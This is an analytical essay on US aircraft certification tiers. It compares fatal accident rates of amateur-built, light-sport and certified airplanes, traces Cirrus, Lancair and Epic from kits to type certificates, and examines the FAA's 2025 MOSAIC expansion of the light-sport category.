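Certification affects equipment most directly. From 2001 to 2010, the NTSB attributed about 24 percent of fatal amateur-built accidents to a failure of the engine or another system, versus 12 percent in the comparison group. Loss of control in flight accounted for 44 percent of fatal amateur-built accidents and 30 percent of those in the comparison group.

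Applying these percentages to the 2010 fatal accident rates gives a rough estimate of how much equipment failures contribute to the gap between the two groups. They caused about 1.27 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in amateur-built aircraft and 0.19 in the comparison group. The difference, 1.08, is about 29 percent of the overall gap of 3.71. Loss of control accounts for about half of the gap. If amateur-built aircraft had suffered equipment failures as rarely as the comparison group, their fatal accident rate would still have been about 2.7 times that group's rate.

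The 29 percent is a useful guide to the scale of the equipment problem, but not an exact measure of the benefit of certification. A type certificate covers an airplane's handling as well as its equipment, and the manufacturer must supply an approved flight manual, so certification might have prevented some of the losses of control. But an engine can fail from age or poor maintenance long after the FAA has approved its design.

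*Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation*, a more recent study of fatal accidents in piston airplanes from 1989 to 2023, found the same doubling. Equipment failure caused twice as large a share of the accidents in amateur-built airplanes as in certified ones. The study uses the same NTSB database as the 2012 study, so it is not fully independent confirmation. The researchers also stress that equipment failures cause only a small minority of fatal accidents in general aviation, where most airplanes are certified.

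The kinds of failure differed too. In certified airplanes, 67 percent of the fatal equipment failures involved the propulsion system, usually because a part had cracked from fatigue or corroded. In 92 percent of the propulsion cases, the engine had not reached its manufacturer's recommended overhaul age. The parts that failed were mostly deep inside the engine, where annual inspections don't check. A type certificate, which the FAA issues when it approves a design, offers limited protection against a crankshaft that cracks decades later.

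Airframe failure was the largest category in amateur-built airplanes, and errors by the kit manufacturer or the builder caused 55 percent of those failures. Design review and factory quality control exist to catch such errors. The ATSB compared the amateur-built accidents with 548 factory-built ones involving airplanes of similar size, landing speed and use. Design faults contributed to 7 of the 63 amateur-built accidents that followed a loss of engine power, and to none of the 89 factory-built ones. One airplane could not stay in the air after its supercharger seized because the supercharger bypass was too small.

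Installing a certified engine helps, but it doesn't prevent all engine failures. In the NTSB's 2011 cases, engine failure caused about 20 percent of the accidents in aircraft with certified engines and about 38 percent of those in aircraft with converted car engines. Failure rates can't be calculated from these percentages because nobody knows how many hours each kind of engine flew. Many of the faults were in the installation. An incorrectly installed coolant hose came loose on one new engine, and a badly placed clamp wore through an oil line on another.

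The 2012 and 2025 findings on airframe failures in amateur-built aircraft can both be true. The NTSB reported in 2012 that structural failures were uncommon, while *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025) attributes 36 percent of fatal equipment failures to the airframe. If equipment failures cause about a quarter of fatal amateur-built accidents, airframe failures cause about 9 percent of those accidents.

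The studies disagree about engines. In the NTSB's data, engine failures caused more fatal amateur-built accidents than all other equipment failures combined, while the later study puts airframes ahead of engines. The researchers suggest that the different years, different categories and small number of accidents explain this. Their search method may also have contributed, because they looked for accident reports that contained "defect," "fatigue," "corrosion" or a word beginning with "separat." A report about a wing that came off would almost certainly contain one of these, but a report about an engine that stopped for unknown reasons might not, and the NTSB could not explain many of the engine failures in 2011. The researchers also put fuel system failures under "other" rather than propulsion. The NTSB's account is probably the better guide to how often engines fail, and the later study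 is probably the better guide to why airframes fail.

### Unfamiliar pilots and new owners

Pilots who crash amateur-built aircraft tend to be experienced but have little time in the type they crash. In the NTSB's data for 2001 to 2010, they had a median of 1,000 flight hours but only 61 in the type of aircraft they crashed, compared with 810 and 152 for accident pilots in the comparison group. The ATSB found a similar gap in experience on type, with 33.5 hours for amateur-built accident pilots and 103.5 for the others. Australian owners who answered a separate survey had a median of 200 hours in amateur-built aircraft, so the accident pilots were unusually inexperienced even for this category.

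Part of the risk comes from flying newly built aircraft. About 9 percent of the American amateur-built aircraft in accidents had flown for fewer than 10 hours, compared with 0.3 percent of the comparison group. In Australia, amateur-built airplanes on test and ferry flights had almost six times as many accidents per hour as those on private flights, and most of these accidents happened during testing. More than half of the testing accidents involved problems with the aircraft or engine, but many others involved only the pilot's handling or planning.

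According to the NTSB's summary, 32 of the 224 accidents in 2011 happened during Phase I, although its detailed analysis includes 34. Eight of the 34 were fatal. Engines failed in 11, and the pilot lost control in flight in 10. The builder was flying in 29 of the 34. The median pilot had 1,000 hours of experience but only four in that model.

The pilot was alone in 32 of the 34 Phase I accidents, so the restrictions in that phase kept most of the risk to the person who had accepted it. But about 85 percent of the year's accidents happened outside Phase I, when the owner may carry passengers. The 224 accidents involved 227 aircraft carrying 300 people, so about 73 of those on board were not the pilot. Sixty-seven people died. These figures exclude harm to people on the ground.

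Amateur-built aircraft are also sold to people who never built an airplane. In 2011, 14 accidents happened on the first flight after someone bought a used amateur-built aircraft, compared with 10 on the first flight of a newly built one. Five of the 14 were fatal, killing six people. The new owner was the pilot in nine of the 14. In one fatal case, a private pilot in Ohio bought a Lancair 235 from its builder and reportedly did not fly it for almost a year. On his first takeoff he lost control and hit trees. The airplane had flown 1,131 hours since 1990, well past its test period. The singer John Denver also died in an amateur-built airplane built by someone else, in 1997. After investigating, the NTSB recommended more training for pilots who switch to an unfamiliar type.

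More than half of the aircraft in the 2011 accidents, 125 of 227, had owners who bought them used. In the EAA survey, only about 27 percent of people with a finished aircraft had bought it used. The NTSB concluded that it could not tell whether used aircraft or those still owned by their builders were at greater risk. The figures would imply that used aircraft crashed about three times as often, but the survey was voluntary, and builders may have been more eager to answer it.

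Training is the obvious way to reduce accidents, but the rules for experimental aircraft make it harder to get. An owner may not charge for the use of an experimental aircraft, even for instruction, without special permission from the FAA. This rule protects paying customers from uncertified aircraft, but it also leaves few aircraft in which a new owner can practice with an instructor before flying alone. The NTSB found that guidance on the permission was poor and varied between FAA regions, and it asked the FAA to publish clearer instructions.

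The safety benefit of training is uncertain. In the EAA survey, 58 percent of builders said they had trained for their new aircraft before its first flight. Investigators found evidence of a training requirement, usually from an insurer, for only 8 percent of the accident pilots. The NTSB took this as a sign that untrained pilots crash more often. But the 8 percent figure leaves out pilots who may have trained voluntarily, so the real difference is probably smaller. The stronger evidence on hours suggests that better access to training could prevent some fatal accidents without requiring builders to certify anything.

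### Counts and rates over time

In the ATSB's data, flying amateur-built airplanes became safer even though accidents rose from an average of 8.5 a year in the first half of the study to about 10 in the second. Flight hours grew much faster than accidents, and the accident rate on private flights fell by about half, from 6.5 to 3.3 per 10,000 hours. The rate for factory-built airplanes fell less, from 1.7 to 1.2, so the gap narrowed. In the United States, the NTSB found that the gap stayed fairly constant between 2001 and 2010.

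The number of amateur-built aircraft in accidents in the United States fell from 227 in 2011 to about 185 in 2014, after correcting the 2014 total for the errors that Kitplanes describes. This drop of almost a fifth doesn't show that the risk fell, because accident numbers vary from year to year and these don't account for hours flown.

*Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* calculates accident rates up to 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted flying. It combines certified and amateur-built airplanes and finds that the rate of fatal accidents from equipment failure was almost the same in 2014–2019 as in 1990–1995, while the rate from other causes fell. The data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 40 percent in the equipment-failure rate to a rise of nearly 70 percent.

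The combined rate is also a poor measure of the rate for homebuilts, since about 90 percent of the general aviation fleet is certified. For amateur-built airplanes alone, the rate of fatal accidents from equipment failure was 47 percent lower in 2008–2013 than in 1996–2001. The drop was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, although the researchers calculated that they had enough data to detect a drop of that size.

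## Kit makers that became certified manufacturers

One argument for tolerating the accident rates of amateur-built aircraft is that kits may lead to better certified airplanes. A company can try out a design on customers who accept the risk, then use what it learns to develop an airplane for type certification. Cirrus, Lancair and Epic all went from kits to certified airplanes. None of them could have paid for certification by selling kits, and their founders no longer control the companies.

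### Cirrus

Alan and Dale Klapmeier started Cirrus in 1984 in their parents' dairy barn in Wisconsin to produce a kit airplane called the VK-30. *Cirrus VK-30*, a history of the airplane, reports that they saved money on the prototype by using junkyard parts, including the control system and nose gear of a Piper Cherokee. The kit, a five-seat composite airplane with a propeller at the back, went on sale in 1987. Plane & Pilot's *Cirrus Design “VK30”* reports that only five were built. By 1993 the brothers had announced that kits were a dead end, according to Aviation Consumer's *Cirrus SR20*. They sold the rights to the VK-30 to an Israeli company that meant to certify it but never completed the process.

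The airplane that Cirrus did certify, the SR20, was a new design with four seats and the propeller in front. According to Cirrus Design's own chronology, the company broke ground on a research building in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1993, flew the first of four planned prototypes in March 1995 and applied for a type certificate a year later. The FAA issued it in 1998, 14 years after the brothers began. The VK-30 kit never reached the strict tier, but the people who had worked on it reached that tier with the SR20. They had learned from the kit how to build a composite airplane, and that very few customers would finish one at home.

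The cost of certifying the SR20 is hard to establish, though sales of five kits can't have covered much of it. Some of the underlying research was public. All-Aero's *Columbia Aircraft Manufacturing Corporation* (2025) traces both the Cirrus and the Lancair designs to AGATE, a NASA program that worked with manufacturers on light airplanes. Flying's *Cirrus Co-Founder Wants to Take Over Jet Program* gives a clearer figure for Cirrus's later jet. Alan Klapmeier, then chairman, thought it needed two more financing rounds of $60 million each to reach certification and production. Cirrus already had more than 350 orders for it. Klapmeier wanted to develop the jet independently, but he would have had to buy the rights from Arcapita Ventures, by then the parent company. Cirrus now belongs to a subsidiary of AVIC, the Chinese government's aircraft manufacturer.

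### Lancair

Lancair, an Oregon kit maker run by Lance Neibauer, certified its four-seat Columbia 300 through a joint venture with Composite Technology Research Malaysia (CTRM), owned by the Malaysian government. Warwick reported in Flight International that CTRM funded the type certificate and then the production certificate, the FAA's separate approval of the manufacturing process. The only public estimate of the cost is around $30 million, which Plane & Pilot's *Going Certified* attributes to "word on the street."

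The company needed money for a production line as well as a certificate, and the partners fell out over who would provide it. Warwick's sources described the dispute as a Malaysian attempt to take control of the venture. Neibauer filed claims against CTRM, including breach of contract, and the settlement released the money and left Americans in control. Production stopped after September 11, 2001, while the company, short of cash again, looked for investors. In January 2003 CTRM bought a controlling interest for more than $50 million, according to Aviation Consumer's *Columbia 300/350*. Flight International put the Malaysian financing that restarted production at "more than $25 million", so the figures may cover different payments. Neibauer sold his interest in the kits in 2005, and the certified business became Columbia Aircraft.

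Columbia's airplanes competed with the Cirrus SR22, which reached the market first and outsold them by a wide margin. In September 2007 a faulty component in the Garmin cockpit displays halted the production line, and Columbia furloughed about 300 people, General Aviation News reported. The company went bankrupt that fall. Cirrus considered bidding but withdrew about a week before the auction because its officials thought bringing the airframes up to Cirrus standards would cost too much. Cessna bought the company. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Cessna 350 400* lists Cessna as the manufacturer from December 5, 2007, under the type certificate that Lancair's joint venture had earned.

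Aviation Consumer later counted about 575 Columbias on the FAA's register. $30 million divided among that many airplanes is about $52,000 each, excluding the cost of certifying the later models.

A type certificate can remain valid after the company that paid for it fails, so an established manufacturer can wait for an entrant to fail and then buy its finished design. This favors incumbents, and it is how Cessna got Columbia's certified composite airplane. But incumbents didn't drive Columbia out of business, as its most damaging competitor was another former kit maker.

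### Epic

Epic intended from the start to build a certified turboprop. Rick Schrameck founded the company in Bend, Oregon, in 2004, and it sold an experimental version, the six-seat LT, to raise capital for certification, according to Flying (2020). Aviation Consumer (2014) reports that buyers spent several weeks at the factory doing supervised work to satisfy the 51-percent rule and could then pay Epic to build the rest. By 2012 an LT built this way cost $1.9 million. It is a stretch to call this program education or recreation, the purposes the law allows. Many buyers probably used it to get a fast, uncertified turboprop.

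The plan to fund certification from kits failed, and Epic went bankrupt in 2009. AVIC, the current owner of Cirrus, bid $4.3 million in cash for Epic's assets. AVweb's *China’s AVIC Wins Epic Auction* reports that the losing bidders included a group of customers whose unfinished airplanes were still in the factory. Wood's *Bidders ‘dividing the spoils’ of Epic Air* (2010) reports that the judge would approve the sale only if AVIC let those customers restart production. Doug King, who led the group and became Epic's chief executive, said in AIN's *Epic Sold to Russian MRO* (2012) that the group eventually bought the assets and licensed the designs to an AVIC company.

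In 2012 the group sold Epic to Engineering LLC, a Russian aircraft maintenance company, which agreed to pay for certification. King hoped to have the certificate in three years, but it took more than seven. AOPA's *Epic E1000 turboprop certified* reports that the FAA approved the E1000, the certified version of the LT, on November 6, 2019.

When Plane & Pilot visited the factory partway through certification, about 150 of Epic's 180 employees were working on it. Epic had a head start because more than 40 of its kit airplanes were already flying. They provided real performance figures, and years of customer requests had settled the design. But every certified airplane has to match the one that passed the tests, while kits had been free to vary. A worker on an LT could fill a wide gap between two parts with extra adhesive. Testing every possible gap would have been a huge job, so Epic bought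 tooling that could hold the gap to a single known width and tested that. It tracked every part by bar code, down to the washers, and planned to load two complete airframes until they broke. It also added ice protection, stall protection and an emergency exit. Some of the analysis showed that certain joints were stronger than necessary, which allowed Epic to save weight.

This fairly illustrates the benefit of the strict tier, since tighter control of parts and joints is meant to prevent the manufacturing and building errors that cause many airframe failures in homebuilt aircraft.

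Plane & Pilot suggests that certifying a turbine airplane of this class from scratch might cost somewhat more than $200 million, and that starting from a refined kit offsets part of that, though how much isn't known. Even at the 2012 price, 40 kits would have brought in only about $76 million, and Epic had to pay for engines, materials and labor out of it. The rest had to come from a wealthy backer. Engineering LLC was a division of S7, a Russian airline group, and McMillin's *Epic Aircraft's E1000 Prepares For Certification* reports that Epic had funding in place through full production. The Source Weekly's *Flying Under the Radar* reports that by 2022 the airline's owner, Vladislav Filev, and his daughter held Epic through a firm in Cyprus. Epic Aircraft (2025) announced that Tanya Eves, a pilot who lives in Silicon Valley, had acquired a majority share in 2024. The company delivered its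 100th certified airplane in September 2025.

### An uncertified display in certified cockpits

Moving equipment between the tiers has cost less than moving whole airplanes. The best-documented case is the electronic flight display, a screen that replaces mechanical dials. A display for a certified airplane traditionally needed either a technical standard order (TSO) authorization, which confirms that it meets an FAA performance standard for that kind of equipment, or a parts manufacturer approval (PMA), which lets a company make parts for certified aircraft. Dynon Avionics avoided the expense of both by selling to owners of experimental and light-sport aircraft. More than 15,000 of those aircraft had Dynon displays by 2016, according to the company's *EFIS-D10A Now STC Approved* (2016).

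In April of that year, the Experimental Aircraft Association, the FAA and Dynon announced a supplemental type certificate that let owners of certain Cessnas and Pipers install one of these displays, the EFIS-D10A. It could replace the primary attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the airplane is banking, climbing or diving. According to EAA (2016), the FAA required neither a TSO authorization nor a PMA. Instead, the partners verified the display against a new ASTM standard for avionics, and EAA flight-tested it in its Cessna 172 while the FAA observed. The unit sold for less than $2,300 and was the first avionics product without a TSO to receive this kind of approval, according to AIN's *EAA Gets STC for ASTM'd Dynon EFIS in Certified Aircraft* (2016).

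Owners didn't have to go through certification themselves, because EAA held one approval that covered a list of models and sold members the right to use it for $100. The FAA soon lengthened the list, and by January 2017 it included Beechcraft, Grumman, Maule and Mooney airplanes (EAA, *More Aircraft Types Approved for Dynon STC*, 2017).

The policy behind the approval was to accept an industry standard in place of the older equipment approvals. The FAA did much the same for angle-of-attack indicators, which warn of an approaching stall and cost as little as $250. Aerospace America reported that the FAA said those indicators could serve as a prototype for other add-on systems. EAA also began working with the FAA on a tiered form of PMA for low-risk safety equipment, according to the Cessna Owner Organization's *Beechcraft, Grumman, Maule, Mooney models added to Cessnas and Pipers on list*.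 An attitude indicator is a harder case than an optional stall warning, because a pilot in cloud who trusts a false reading can lose control of the airplane.

Service in the light tier could supply good evidence on that point. If 15,000 aircraft each fly about 45 hours a year, roughly the average for homebuilts, their displays run for a total of 675,000 hours a year. No test program for a $2,300 instrument could match that. But nobody can calculate a failure rate unless somebody records the failures, and EAA's announcement did not give a failure rate.

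Established avionics makers had reason to dislike the decision, since they had paid for approvals that a competitor could now skip. 50SKYSHADES's *Non-certified avionics coming to certified airplanes* describes some of them as puzzled by it. Dynon has since retired the product line, and EAA no longer sells the approval.

### The companies and ideas that took other routes

Cirrus, Lancair and Epic are a selective sample. Plane & Pilot observes that not very many companies have certified a kit-based design, and there appears to be no published count of those that tried. A proper count would start with every company that ever sold a kit, then record how many announced a certified version, how many applied for certification, how many succeeded and how many were still in business ten years later. Without that count, these cases show that a kit maker can become a certified manufacturer but give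 little indication of how likely it is to succeed.

The known failures suggest the chances are poor. The VK-30 never got its certificate, and Glasair never applied for one. Epic's original plans included two jets, but every model it has certified is a version of the same turboprop. In 2012 it was also selling a smaller, faster kit called the Escape, which it had no plans to certify. We know of companies like these only because a reporter happened to ask about them or they later succeeded with something else.

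Some new technology reaches amateur builders from elsewhere. Ric Peri of the Aircraft Electronics Association told Aerospace America that when he entered the business, 40 years earlier, new technology tended to appear first in military, space or airline use and then "drift downward". He thought the growth of experimental aircraft might be starting to reverse that pattern. The kits borrowed heavily from government research and certified aircraft. The VK-30 used a NASA wing section as well as its secondhand Piper parts, and the Epic LT had a new Pratt & Whitney turboprop engine of a kind already common in certified airplanes. Tablet computers came from outside aviation. They spread quickly among pilots, according to AOPA's David Oord, because they were cheap, useful and not regulated by the FAA.

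### Who could afford to cross

The light tier made experiments cheap enough for two brothers with access to a barn and a junkyard. A type certificate was still expensive, and a good kit did not guarantee the money for one. Lancair's certificate depended on funding from a company owned by the Malaysian government, and Epic's on funding from the owner of a Russian airline. The kits may still have helped to attract that capital. Engineering LLC was buying a design that had already flown for years, which is a much safer investment than a drawing. If so, experience in the light tier reduced investors' risk, even where it removed only part of the cost. A kit maker with an equally good airplane and no such backer would have remained a kit maker, and would be missing from the record of certified airplanes.

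## Light-sport aircraft and the 2025 expansion of the category

Until 2004, a kit maker without a wealthy backer had little chance of selling finished airplanes, because each design needed a type certificate. That year the FAA created the light-sport category, which lets a manufacturer sell complete aircraft after declaring that they meet an industry standard. The agency at first limited the category to small, slow aircraft, but in 2025 it removed or relaxed most of those limits.

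### The 2004 limits and the maker's declaration

A light-sport aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 pounds at takeoff, or 1,430 if it operated from water. It could have no more than two seats and one piston engine, and its top speed in level flight could not exceed 120 knots, about 138 miles per hour. Its stalling speed, the slowest speed at which the wings can hold it up, could not exceed 45 knots with the flaps retracted. Landing gear generally had to be fixed. The category excluded helicopters but included airplanes, gliders, powered parachutes, balloons and weight-shift-control "trikes," which the pilot steers by shifting weight beneath the wing.

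The same rule created a pilot certificate that is easier to earn. A sport pilot needs at least 20 hours of flight training, half the minimum for a private pilot, and can usually fly with a driver's license instead of a medical certificate. The rule therefore affected both who flew and what they flew, which complicates later comparisons of accident rates.

Manufacturers, pilots, mechanics and regulators can take part in ASTM's Committee F37, which writes the standards. Separate standards cover airframes, engines, propellers, production tests and other areas. The manufacturer checks its aircraft against these standards and signs a statement of compliance for each one it delivers. It must also watch for safety problems after the sale and issue directives to correct them. A new firm doesn't have to wait for a regulator to approve its design, but its future competitors may have helped write the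 standards it must meet.

### What the FAA still checks

The FAA approves neither the design nor the production of a light-sport aircraft. According to the FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions*, a maker must notify the agency at least six months before it delivers the first aircraft of a new model, so that inspectors can schedule an audit, which they carry out only if they have the resources. Audits by outside firms are voluntary. The FAA does issue an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, after receiving an application that includes the maker's statement. If a model later turns out to be unsafe, the agency can order owners to correct the problem.

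In 2010 the FAA assessed 14 manufacturers and found that most of the facilities could not fully substantiate their declarations that their aircraft met the required standards. According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023), the proposal that led to the 2025 rule, the agency decided it needed to be more involved than it had intended in 2004. The FAA then set up a program of regular audits. Missing records don't prove that an aircraft is unsafe, but a declaration without them provides little assurance that it is safe.

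Since July 2026, the people who judge compliance and the person who signs the statement must be trained to do so. The FAA advises buyers to ask the manufacturer for its training records and audit reports. Few buyers of a certified airplane would think to ask, because the FAA has already examined the design.

### How many makers entered and survived

By the FAA's count, makers had produced more than 200 models and 5,321 aircraft under the 2004 rule by January 2023. The FAA's *2020 Continued Operational Safety (COS) Report* (2021) lists 82 known manufacturers in 2014 and 51 active ones in 2020. The drop partly reflects a new definition, adopted in 2016, that leaves out makers with little or no current production. Even so, at least 31 of the 82 had stopped or nearly stopped selling in the United States by 2020. Under the new definition, the number of active makers fell from 59 in 2016 to 51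 in 2020. The published counts start in 2013 and may miss firms that failed earlier.

These companies shared a tiny market, in which the light-sport fleet grew by about 130 aircraft in 2019, or fewer than three for each of the 48 active makers. The whole 2020 fleet came to about 60 aircraft per active maker, so if each had needed $100 million to design and certify its product, Flying's figure for a four-seat airplane, it would have had to recover more than $1.6 million per aircraft. A two-seater should cost less to certify, but few of these firms could have paid even a tenth of that $100 million. The lighter tier therefore probably let in dozens of companies that a type certificate would have kept out. However, 27 of the 51 were foreign, and some presumably already built similar aircraft for customers at home, so the tier did not create all of them.

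The middle tier did not obviously favor incumbents either. Cessna entered it with a two-seat trainer, the Skycatcher, but stopped making the airplane after five years, according to Kitplanes' *Special Light Sport Airplane Accidents*.

### Accident rates

The FAA expected light-sport aircraft to have a fatal accident rate between those of amateur-built and certified aircraft. It compared light-sport airplanes with amateur-built and certified airplanes that also had a single piston engine and fixed landing gear, starting with 2011 because of gaps in the available data. The rates fell in the expected order, and the agency concluded that this validated the 2004 rule. The discussion in its proposal to expand the category gives the ranking but not the rates, which the FAA placed in the public docket. In a comment on the proposal, Meredith Holladay called the safety data limited and skewed to support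 it. The final rule, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), again cites the "successful safety record" of light-sport aircraft as a reason for expanding the category.

Light-sport aircraft had roughly 3.1 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours from 2011 through 2019, based on the FAA's yearly counts of 50 fatal accidents and about 1.62 million hours in total. The rate is rough because the accident counts follow fiscal years, the hours follow calendar years, and the FAA had to estimate the hours for 2011. Trikes raise the rate. They made up 6 percent of the fleet in 2020 but had 17 of the 74 fatal accidents since 2004. If each class of aircraft flew in proportion to its numbers, the rate for airplanes alone would be about 2.7.

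*Personal Flying Accident Rates of Selected Light Sport Aircraft* (Mills, 2016), by two researchers at the FAA's medical institute, separately estimated rates for personal flying from combined data for 2009, 2010, 2012 and 2013. It also covered experimental light-sport aircraft, a group that includes former ultralights and light-sport kits. The table compares these results with the NTSB's figures for amateur-built aircraft, all in fatal accidents per 100,000 hours.

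| Source and years | Factory-built light-sport | Experimental | Other aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, 2010 | – | 5.3 (amateur-built) | 1.6 (comparable aircraft) |
| Mills, four years from 2009 to 2013 | 3.8 | 6.0 (light-sport only) | 2.6 (all other personal flying) |
| Calculated from FAA counts, 2011–2019 | 3.1 | – | – |

These figures support the FAA's ranking, but they are based on small numbers of fatal accidents. Mills's light-sport rate is based on 13, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 6.5. One additional fatal accident in a year raises the annual rate by about 0.5. In 2016, light-sport aircraft had ten fatal accidents, and their rate was about as high as the rate for amateur-built aircraft in 2010.

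Aviation Consumer's *LSA Accident Review* put the light-sport rate at 1.6, against 0.93 for all general aviation. The light-sport figure is about half the rate the FAA's counts imply, so the exact level remains uncertain. But each of these comparisons shows a higher rate for light-sport aircraft than for general aviation as a whole. The FAA had aimed for a fatal accident rate no higher than in other personal flying, and on this evidence it had not achieved that.

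*A Comparison of Special Category Light-Sport and Corresponding Type-Certificated Aircraft Safety* (Anderson, Stolzer and Boyd, 2018) found a far larger gap, with light-sport airplanes having 15 times as many accidents per hour as similar certified airplanes. This is almost certainly too high, because the researchers counted accidents only in certified airplanes of up to 1,321 pounds but divided them by the hours of all single-engine piston airplanes with one to three seats. The total therefore included hours flown by airplanes such as the Cessna 152, whose accidents were excluded because it weighs more than 1,321 pounds at takeoff. The resulting rate for certified airplanes was 1.3 accidents per 100,000 hours, whereas the NTSB found 9.49 for its comparison group in 2010.

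In the study, pilots in light-sport accidents had about half as much experience in their type of airplane as pilots in accidents involving certified airplanes, and more of them were students. About 40 percent of the light-sport accidents happened during landing. In nearly half of those, the pilot had misjudged the flare, when the airplane levels off just above the runway.

The FAA attributed 64 of the 74 fatal accidents through September 2020 to the pilot and linked the other ten to design, manufacturing or wing failure. This suggests that F37's standards kept out most fatal design errors, or at least that few came to light. The pilots' large share of the accidents also limits what anyone can conclude from the ranking of the three tiers, because light-sport aircraft had a different mix of pilots from the other two. They also flew more hours a year than amateur-built aircraft. The FAA's test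 was lenient too, since any rate between about 1.6 and 5.3 would have confirmed its expectation.

### Designing to 1,320 pounds

A weight limit forces a designer to trade one useful thing for another. Suppose an airplane with a 1,320-pound limit carries two 190-pound people and 20 gallons of gasoline, at 6 pounds a gallon. The people and fuel weigh 500 pounds, which leaves 820 for the structure, engine, seats and instruments. If the designer adds a 40-pound whole-airplane parachute, 40 pounds must come out elsewhere. Taking it all from the fuel would mean carrying nearly 7 fewer gallons, a third of the supply.

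The FAA came to believe that the weight limit was making aircraft less safe because it kept manufacturers from including parachutes, airbags, stall-resistant airframes, better crash protection for the cabin, stronger landing gear and larger fuel tanks. Very light airplanes also bounce around more in turbulence, which gives the pilot more to do. The agency granted manufacturers 11 exemptions from the limit, the largest allowing 1,850 pounds, after finding that the extra weight would permit safety improvements and reduce the likelihood of fatal accidents.

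Anderson and colleagues raised the possibility that weak landing gear may help explain the many landing accidents, but they did not test it. An event without serious injury counts as an accident only if the aircraft suffers substantial damage, so stronger gear could keep some poor landings from being counted as accidents. It would save few lives, however, because only seven of the 501 light-sport accidents and incidents during landing through 2021 were fatal.

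A threshold, whether for an aircraft's weight or for the computing power used to train an AI model, gives makers a reason to design right up to it. The light-sport weight limit also penalized safety equipment, because an airbag's weight counted toward it like any other.

### What MOSAIC changed

The 2025 rule is called MOSAIC, for Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification. It replaced the old definition with performance-based rules in a new Part 22, and makers still use consensus standards to comply. The FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025) sets out the old and new limits:

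| | 2004 rule | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff weight | 1,320 lb, or 1,430 lb on water | No set limit |
| Seats | 2 | 4 in airplanes, 2 in other aircraft |
| Stalling speed of airplanes | 45 knots, flaps retracted | 61 knots, flaps extended |
| Top speed in level flight | 120 knots | 250 knots |
| Engine | One piston engine | Any type or number |
| Landing gear | Fixed, with exceptions | Fixed or retractable |

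Helicopters can now also qualify, as can powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. Owners may use some light-sport aircraft for paid aerial work, but they still may not carry passengers or cargo for hire.

According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, MOSAIC took effect in two main steps. The changes for pilots and maintenance began on October 22, 2025, and the rules for certifying aircraft followed on July 24, 2026. Sport pilots could therefore fly many existing certified airplanes nine months before anyone could sell a new one under Part 22. They may fly four-seat airplanes but can still carry only one passenger, and the airplane's stalling speed may not exceed 59 knots with flaps retracted.

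Stalling speed has replaced weight as the main constraint on size. The weight a wing can support at its stalling speed increases with the square of that speed, so raising the stalling speed from 45 to 54 knots lets the same wing support (54/45)², or 1.44, times as much weight. A larger wing can support even more. The FAA originally proposed a limit of 54 knots, with flaps retracted, both for light-sport aircraft and for the airplanes sport pilots may fly. It expected this to hold airplanes to about 3,000 pounds, and said the figure balanced room for safety equipment against the need to land slowly. FLYING's *FAA Finalizes Major Overhaul of Light Sport Aircraft Rules* reports that the agency raised both limits after receiving more than 1,300 comments.

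The new measure, stall speed, reflects the danger more directly, since a slower landing makes a crash easier to survive. It also lets designers add an airbag if the wing can carry the extra weight. The new top speed limit of 250 knots should hardly affect design. The FAA examined 117 light airplanes that met its proposed stall-speed limit, and the fastest reached 220 knots.

However, the old accident record is weaker evidence for the new aircraft than the FAA suggests. Nearly all light-sport experience since 2004 comes from aircraft at or below the old weight limit. A 3,000-pound airplane at 54 knots has about 3.3 times the kinetic energy of a 1,320-pound airplane at 45 knots. Mills had urged caution about extending sport pilots' privileges to heavier and faster aircraft with more passengers. The FAA answers that a heavier airplane can protect its occupants better and is steadier in rough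 air. That is reasonable engineering, but within this category the agency could test it only on the exempted aircraft.

MOSAIC also relaxed one safeguard, the rule that owners of light-sport aircraft must follow the manufacturer's safety directives. Owners may now ignore these directives unless the FAA issues its own airworthiness directive. This spares them the cost of unnecessary work, but it also means that a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault cannot require owners to fix it.

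### Will buyers move up from homebuilts?

The old limits made it harder for the FAA to draw buyers away from experimental aircraft, as it had hoped to do. AVweb's *MOSAIC Is Here* explains that homebuilts offered performance that factory-built light-sport aircraft could not match. The new limits should suit most people who would otherwise choose a homebuilt. Only 131 of the 27,486 amateur-built aircraft on the FAA's register in December 2022 had more than four seats.

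At the rates above, moving 100,000 flight hours from amateur-built to light-sport aircraft would prevent about 2.2 fatal accidents, while moving the same number from certified to light-sport aircraft would cause about 1.5. Together, these shifts would reduce fatal accidents only if at least seven hours moved from amateur-built aircraft for every ten that moved from certified aircraft.

This calculation assumes that a pilot's risk changes with the airplane, which is only partly true. Someone who flies carelessly in a homebuilt will probably fly carelessly in a factory-built airplane too. Many builders also want the project itself, or the savings from doing their own labor, and a better factory airplane offers neither. The safety benefit of switching to a factory-built airplane may also be shrinking. The FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that in 2024 general aviation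 had its lowest fatal accident rate since tracking began in 2009, and that experimental and amateur-built aircraft showed particular improvement.

### The first aircraft under the new rules

The FAA accepted the new standards on July 16, 2026, eight days before manufacturers needed them. Aero Corner's *The FAA’s MOSAIC Rules Take Effect* (2026) lists one standard each for airplanes, gliders and gyroplanes, and a fourth for powered-lift aircraft and multicopters. The fourth standard could open the category to companies developing small electric aircraft for private owners.

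Van's Aircraft, the kit manufacturer, delivered the first airplane that month, a two-seat RV-12, at the EAA's annual fly-in in Oshkosh, Wisconsin. The RV-12 design predates MOSAIC. According to AviationPros' *EAA AirVenture 2026 Welcomes First Aircraft Ever Built Under MOSAIC Rules* (2026), the buyer planned to lease the airplane to a flight school in Tennessee. Flight schools mostly use certified trainers, so it is more likely to replace a certified trainer than a homebuilt. A single sale proves little, but this one illustrates how the new category competes with the tier above it as well as the one below.

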